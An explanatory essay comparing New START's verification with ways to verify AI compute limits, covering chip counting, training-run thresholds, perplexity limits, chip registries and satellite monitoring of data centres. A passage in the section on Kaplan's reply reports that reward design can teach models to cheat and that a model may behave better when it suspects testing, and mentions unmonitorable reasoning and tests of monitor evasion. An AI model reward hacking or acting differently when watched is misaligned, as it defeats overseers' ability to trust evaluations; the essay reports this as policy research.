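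START I expired in December 2009. The United States and Russia signed its replacement, New START, in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not.

New START counted the warheads actually on each ballistic missile. If one missile carried four and another of the same type carried eight, they counted as twelve. Bombers still counted as one warhead each, whatever they carried. Counting the actual warheads on missiles was more accurate than attribution, but a crew could add warheads to a missile without changing anything a satellite could see.

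The same rule applied to submarine missiles. A launch tube counted toward the limit of 800 from the day its submarine entered the water, even if the tube was empty, and toward the limit of 700 only while it held a missile. The United States planned to disable four of the 24 tubes on each of its fourteen Trident submarines, which would remove 56 tubes from the count.

Verification began with lists that the two governments exchanged every six months, giving the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons. They also reported changes between exchanges. Each missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could compare with the list. A missile with an unlisted number, or one at the wrong base, would have been evidence of an error or a violation. These serial numbers were simpler than the tags proposed for cruise missiles because ballistic missiles were large,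 few, and already subject to limits and inspections.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, with as little as 32 hours' notice. Before the inspectors at those bases chose a missile, the hosts had to state how many warheads each missile at the base carried. For a submarine, the inspectors picked one tube on a vessel in port. The crew opened the front of that missile and covered each warhead, and the inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the declaration.

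The nose of a missile sometimes held equipment other than warheads, and the hosts could declare such an object non-nuclear. Inspectors could then check it with a neutron detector. This use of radiation detection was safer than the one on the *Slava*, because inspectors only needed to confirm that no warhead was present and did not have to record the characteristics of a real one.

The hosts could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so a small sample put many declarations at risk of being checked. Suppose that one missile in ten carried extra warheads and that inspectors opened ten missiles at random in a year. They would have about a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of missing every violation, and so about a 65% chance of finding at least one. The real chance depended on how many inspections went to bomber bases and whether the hosts could remove the extra warheads in time. Missiles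 on patrol also escaped inspection until their submarine returned, because its position had to stay secret.

### What made a weapon countable

Size only partly explains the difficulty. A warhead is smaller than a cruise missile, yet inspectors could count warheads once they were attached to a missile in a known launcher. They could not count the spare warheads in storage, which New START did not limit. The INF Treaty succeeded with land-based cruise missiles as small as the ones at sea because it allowed no legal version that an illegal missile could be mistaken for.

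A weapon was easiest to count if it had to pass through a known place, looked different from permitted equipment, and could not quickly move or change its role. Submarine launch tubes met all three conditions, but nuclear cruise missiles at sea met none reliably, even with inspectors on shore. Warheads inside missiles became countable only because each side declared where its warheads were and let the other open a missile of its choice.

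Unlike satellite observation of a harbour, this last arrangement depended on continued consent, because a government could close its bases to inspectors in a day.

### The end of inspections and of the treaty

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. On 21 February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sending Russia its own data. For the treaty's last three years, each side relied on satellites, other intelligence and the other's word.

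New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake agreement to avoid drastic steps for six months while the governments discussed a future deal. The six months ended without a deal. In *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant recounts that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

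In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

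The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and launch tubes by satellite, but New START's ban on interfering with those satellites or concealing weapons from them has lapsed. Neither side can now inspect the other's missiles to count the warheads inside. This matters most for submarines, since either navy could add warheads to missiles in its existing tubes without building anything visible by satellite.

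## What would be counted in AI: chips, data centres or training runs?

SALT II's negotiators limited launch tubes, which satellites could see, instead of warheads. Negotiators of a compute cap would face a similar choice among limiting chips, the data centres that hold them, or the operations in a single training run. Chips and data centres are easier to observe, but a training run is closer to what supporters of a cap want to control.

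### Counting operations

Chips rarely run at full speed, so an estimate of how many operations they perform has to include their utilisation:

*operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it sustains in practice. Chips run below their peak because they often have to wait for data from memory or from one another. A chip with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000.

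A developer can also estimate the total from the model itself. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to predict each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those the formula includes only the active parameters.

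An outsider might learn the number of chips, their peak speed and perhaps how long they ran. But utilisation, parameters and tokens are in the developer's records. If analysts assume a utilisation of 40% and the true figure is 20%, their estimate of the compute used will be double the true amount. An inspector with access to the records could calculate the total once from the chips' speed, running time and utilisation and again from the parameters and tokens, then ask about any gap.

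### What each limit would forbid

A country limited to 10,000 of these chips could still carry out a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but it would need 290 days and could do little else with the chips. A country with a million chips and a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per run could finish a permitted run in about seven hours and complete more than 1,200 in a year.

A limit on chips restrains everything a developer does with computing power, including small experiments and serving customers, while a limit on training runs affects only the largest projects. If the main danger is one unusually capable model, a limit on training runs targets it more directly. But it does much less to limit the overall speed of AI research or the number of copies of a model that can work at once.

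Data centres vary too much in size to be limited by number, so a limit would have to apply to their electrical capacity. An H100 chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A limit in megawatts would allow more computation as chips became more energy-efficient. It would also apply to data centres that do no AI work.

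| Unit | What an outsider could observe | What a limit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factories, sales and shipments | What the chips are computing |
| Data centre power | Buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Which chips are inside, and how efficient they are |
| Operations in one run | Very little without the developer's records | Many smaller runs, and heavy use after training |

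### A type rule for chips

A chip-counting rule modelled on SALT II's type rule for MIRVed missiles would count every chip of a given model at that model's highest measured speed, so inspectors would not need to know how each chip was used. In most cases, each side could measure that speed itself by buying and testing a chip, which was not an option with Soviet missiles.

The rule would overcount heavily, partly because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), writes that older AI chips are usually about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that Nvidia's newer Rubin is 4.4 times as fast. The chip in the example would then count at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, five times what it sustained in training. If it spent a quarter of its time on training, the rule would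 overstate its contribution twentyfold.

This overcount would matter because it would be uneven. If it were even, negotiators could simply raise the ceiling to match. A weather service, or a company that only runs finished models for customers, would use up as much of a national quota as a developer training new models with the same number of chips. Chips in small, scattered clusters would also count in full, even though slow connections make a large training run on them impractical. SALT II's type rule overcounted too, but it counted only nuclear weapons.

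Chip designers could also design chips that fall just below a treaty's threshold. After the United States restricted exports of fast AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with connections slow enough to fall outside the rule. The United States tightened the rule a year later to cover it. A treaty would need a way to add new chip types quickly, and would probably need to count slower chips at a lower weight instead of excluding them.

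### What belongs to one run?

A limit on training runs needs a definition of where a run begins and ends. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that even if inspectors can confirm that a developer obeyed a rule such as "fewer than X operations", somebody must separately show that the rule addresses the danger.

Developers now train large models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training software adjusts it according to how well it did. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token rather than six, so the earlier formula no longer gives the total. A cap on pretraining alone would leave reinforcement learning unlimited, although it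 now accounts for much of what models can do. California's law on frontier AI avoids this gap by counting the computation used in reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning along with that of the original run.

Fine-tuning is further training, usually brief, that adapts a finished model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on a model this year and the same again on improving it next year. Each run is under 10<sup>26</sup>, but together they total 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers may already do this routinely. Nesov infers from published data that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic both continue to train existing models, and guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5.0. A cumulative count seems the only sensible rule, but it requires a record of which earlier models each model was trained from.

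It also raises the question of who is responsible when one company fine-tunes another's model. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission proposed treating the company doing the fine-tuning as the provider of a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold makes sense for assigning legal duties, but as a limit it would miss a great deal, because much less fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

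Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student may need 10<sup>25</sup> operations where its teacher needed 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and a cap that ignored the teacher's training would allow the student. Negotiators could write a type rule for ancestry, under which every student inherited its teacher's total. This would greatly overcount some models, such as a small translation program distilled from a very large model. It would also be hard to apply to a student whose developer had collected the teacher's answers through an ordinary customer account.

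A developer could also split a run across several sites. If ten data centres each perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and regularly exchange updates to one model, they are carrying out a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It is less clear how to count ten specialist models that never exchange updates but work together once finished. Baker and colleagues say inspectors would have to rule out large, decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres.

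Finally, a run limit does not cover what happens after training. The dense model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce one token. Another 10<sup>26</sup> operations would produce 100 trillion tokens, three times as much text as the model was trained on. The owner could use them for longer reasoning about hard problems, for AI agents that do research, or as training material for the next model. A chip limit would restrict all of these uses, but it would not distinguish them from harmless ones.

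### The thresholds in law

Some laws set compute thresholds above which developers have extra duties, but none yet caps compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the Commission can change. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass it in about three days.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't adjust for numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10<sup>26</sup>, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology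 outlet 机器之心. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These definitions may soon change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a review intended to keep the term "frontier developer" limited to companies at the frontier. Recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

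### How fast a fixed number loosens

The review comes after the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold missed several of the advanced models it was meant to pick out. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and often far fewer. BackslashN adds that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company had not moved the work to a stage the figure left out. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had been asking since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>.

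The main reason is algorithmic progress, or better training methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes this as a gain in "software efficiency". Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, a model that takes 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take 10<sup>26</sup> in two years, and a cap would have to fall to an eighth of its level in that time to stay equally strict.

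Progress in 2026 may have been at least this fast. Nesov guesses that methods new that year made pretraining about three times as efficient. If so, and if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer with the new methods could match it with about 10<sup>26</sup>. These are an outsider's inferences from published curves, and the most capable Claude models may well be among the minority above McCandlish's line. But 10,000 chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 290 days, and the largest developers use much larger installations than that.

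BackslashN calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because less powerful, unmonitored clusters would become dangerous sooner. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. That seems right, but nobody has established how much that is.

The disclosure weakens the case for a run limit more than the case for a chip limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But 机器之心 reports that he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it to run experiments, generate artificial training data and do reinforcement learning. A limit on the total stock of chips would restrict that work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development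 inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how developers divide their compute between uses, which would cover at least some of what a count of single runs leaves out.

### OpenAI's proposal to measure prediction

Another response to algorithmic progress is to stop counting operations and measure the model. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test text, the evaluator notes the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then, over *n* tokens:

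*loss = −(1/n) × the sum of ln p*, and *perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower figures mean better prediction. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November.

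Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Better training methods would not loosen a limit on loss, because it does not depend on how many operations a developer uses to reach that loss. Evaluators could also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, which would give some warning of what the finished model might do.

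Comparing companies is harder because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way. In tests of 19 models, *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that this alone could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) shows that the length of the test passages also affects perplexity. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, which Anthropic presumably does not have, so we cannot tell which model predicts better by comparing OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. This problem looks solvable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily make a shared test set.

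Larsen and colleagues worry more about manipulation. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a company could do something subtler, or make a legitimate change to its training method that also made the loss look worse. Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to keep discovering better methods while the limit holds. If the limit were later relaxed or broken, or if a rival stole the methods, progress could jump. They still support the proposal as a start, and would add limits on the search for better pretraining methods.

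### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's losses and argued against basing a limit on loss. Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports it. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

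| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before.

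Kaplan also considers loss too easy to manipulate. Customers do not pay for a low loss, so a developer could lose almost nothing by making it worse, for example by changing how training ends, and still get a strong model after reinforcement learning. To make a capability score look worse, the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

A limit on loss might also push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the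 auditors. OpenAI worries instead that stronger pretraining lets models do more unwritten reasoning that nobody can monitor. Kaplan agrees that this is a real risk but thinks it is the smaller one.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI research AI systems do. Independent evaluators with the same access as staff would test models before release. Both companies have agreed to this in principle.

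Every one of these measurements requires somebody inside the company. That may work between two American developers who publish their figures voluntarily, but rival governments would find it much harder to accept. For them, the stock of chips is probably the better starting point, because they could estimate at least part of it without the developer's help.

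## At what stage is AI hardware hardest to hide?

Soviet missile submarines were easiest to count in the few shipyards that built them, before they went to sea. AI chips also come from very few factories, and many end up in large buildings that satellites can photograph. In between, the chips travel as ordinary cargo, which is when most known smuggling has happened.

Analysts compare chips of different speeds by converting them to H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by an Nvidia H100's, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100s.

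### Few factories

The finest patterns on a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print them onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, which do the calculations. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic chips with data fast enough to keep them calculating.

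In advanced packaging, a factory joins the logic and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative at a comparable scale.

| Stage | Firms or sites | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One maker | ASML, its customers and Dutch export officials |
| Advanced logic | TSMC makes almost all of it | TSMC, its customers and its equipment suppliers |
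| HBM | Three main makers | The makers and their customers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC does most of it | TSMC and its customers |
| Server assembly, sale and shipping | Several large server makers and many resellers | Sellers, buyers and customs officials |
| Installation | About 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW | Satellite analysts, electricity companies and local officials |
| Resale | About 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips in China in 2024 | Buyers and, occasionally, journalists |
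| Scrapping | Unknown | Owners and recyclers |

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre because so few companies are involved. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They argue that a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex. A secret factory might become feasible if simpler chips were enough for a dangerous model, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre that used its chips.

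Analysts could count submarines in photographs, but a photograph of a chip factory does not show how many chips have left it by truck. That number has to come from company records or inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting the factories.

The two sides would also have to trust the records. TSMC's largest customers are American, so Beijing would probably want its own inspectors to check the company's figures, but Taiwan's disputed status would complicate those inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

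### China's own chips

A count at TSMC would miss most of the AI chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs the leading ones, called Ascend. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines, and many come out faulty. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

Huawei's output depends heavily on how much HBM it can get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts the total computing power Nvidia produces at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

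The shortage helps verification because analysts who can estimate Huawei's supply of HBM can set an upper limit on its production of AI chips without entering an SMIC factory. The supply will become harder to estimate as more of the memory comes from Chinese factories, and the limit would not account for smuggled memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. That output would be small commercially, but far more than one large training run needs.

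For the next few years, China's imports of AI chips may matter more than its domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. A verifier would therefore have to track chips after they are sold.

### Chips that disappear after sale

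Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the last two groups, but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

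Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Epoch AI compiled these figures, it had traced only about 15% of the chips to specific data centres. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better records, and calls for a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

American export controls partly test how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Smugglers have moved many advanced chips to China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

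Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000. The two results are close, but both have wide ranges. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of it, a rate based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

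Two cases account for most of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that servers worth $510 million reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's equipment. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations in Epoch AI's total.

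Other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Two years earlier, it had forecast that even very successful smugglers would take only about 4% of the AI chips made in 2025. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. A limit on each country's use of computing power would have to cover rented chips as well.

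Smuggling might be harder under a treaty. Selling restricted American chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities have little reason to stop it. A mutual cap would require both governments to police their own markets. That would help against private smugglers, but much less if a government itself wanted the hidden chips.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, much as New START's data exchanges did for missiles. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also argues for tracking chips instead of data centres, because analysts may be unable to find every data centre.

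*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that requires less. Governments would have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but would not have to register every chip. The paper predicts that few loose chips will remain once governments have catalogued all the clusters. That looks optimistic, because about a million chips are unaccounted for.

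A registry also depends on honest entries. Somebody found the gap between Megaspeed's imports and its installed equipment only by comparing the two. A registry would make such comparisons routine, but inspectors would still have to visit data centres and read serial numbers.

Location verification could reduce the number of visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This test could show that a chip sold to Malaysia had not moved to Beijing, but it could not identify the building. A slow reply may only mean the network is busy, and an offline chip does not reply.

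In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. By December, Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from network delays. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it was of limited use against anyone who wanted to hide chips.

Chips already in use are the largest gap in any registry, but their share of the total could shrink quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. If the world's total capacity also grew 2.5-fold a year and every new chip went into a registry, today's chips would make up 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two.

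A strict cap would slow growth in the number of chips, so unregistered chips would remain a large share of the total until they wore out. A registry would therefore be more useful if governments started it well before agreeing on a cap.

A registry would also need a rule for scrapped chips. Satellites could photograph a navy dismantling its launchers, but nobody outside a data centre can tell whether a chip reported as scrapped still works. Inspectors would probably have to watch the chip being destroyed or examine the remains.

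### How analysts find data centres

Outsiders don't need permission to watch a large data centre being built. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts do this with satellite pictures, local permits and company statements. For example, after reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of the county for newly cleared land, found a group of large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

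Three features distinguish most AI data centres from warehouses. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or beside the building, diesel generators stand in rows along the walls, and an electrical substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, companies usually need an air quality permit for the generators, and the application may state their number and capacity, though many other countries publish less such information.

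From the cooling equipment, analysts estimate IT power, which is the electricity the computing hardware can draw:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)*

Suppose a site has 100 MW of IT power and each chip draws one kilowatt. With Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.74, the site would hold about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would put the count anywhere from 41,000 to 80,000 chips, and uncertainty about the type of chip would widen that range.

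Analysts estimate cooling capacity well when they identify the cooling equipment correctly. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Pictures can also contradict a company's account. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structure was complete. But a satellite picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, where permits covered 15. xAI removed some of them after public complaints.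 Both sites were already known, and FAS considers satellite pictures much better for following construction than for discovering new sites or monitoring finished ones.

### Horinger and the largest sites

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn about a site in a secretive country. The table gives the main steps from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and the capacity figures are for the whole site.

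| Date | Observation or forecast | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Workers clear the land after an official ceremony | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Fans are turning at Building 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 4, with cars parked outside | 41,000 | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Fans are turning at Building 5 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Forecast: Building 2 opens | 104,000 | 216 MW |
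| February 2028 | Forecast: Building 6 opens | 141,000 | 351 MW |

Epoch AI's monitoring of the site resembles the way American analysts followed the first Typhoon submarine at Severodvinsk. In March 2026, Epoch AI judged that Building 4 was not yet fully operating, because a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible above its cooling towers. The first building opened 20 months after land clearing began, which gave observers plenty of warning. But analysts could not see the chips, so they inferred the number partly from the types Huawei was producing and from a report that about 76% of the area's server racks were in use.

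Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, but only 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity, so an analyst who knew only the site's power consumption could badly misjudge its capacity.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first by IT power in November, with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 is second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is third with 824 MW. These figures are typically off by a factor of up to 1.4, so the true order could be different. The power record has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months.

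Sites this large are nearly impossible to build unnoticed. The press has already reported on a one-gigawatt data centre that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is said to be planning at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, though even part of it may not open until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on sites of about 100 MW or more that opened in 2024 or later. Intelligence agencies can also use sources that Epoch AI lacks.

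### Small buildings and scattered chips

Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container |

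The estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 MW is based on a single test. In that test, a program that searched satellite pictures recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and a better program might recognise smaller sites. Larger data centres may also escape detection, since Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

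Electricity records would help only a little. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Below 1 MW, there are thousands or millions of similar customers.

A developer might also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart point out that about 500 existing data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity, so a distributed run would not require a suspicious new building. More efficient chips make this easier each year by reducing the electricity needed for the same number of operations.

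The draft superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so monitors would have to rely on declarations, sales records and whistleblowers. Under one phase-in the draft suggests, governments would first declare all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, then those with more than 10,000 over the next 30 days, and so on for smaller ones.

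### How large could a hidden cluster be?

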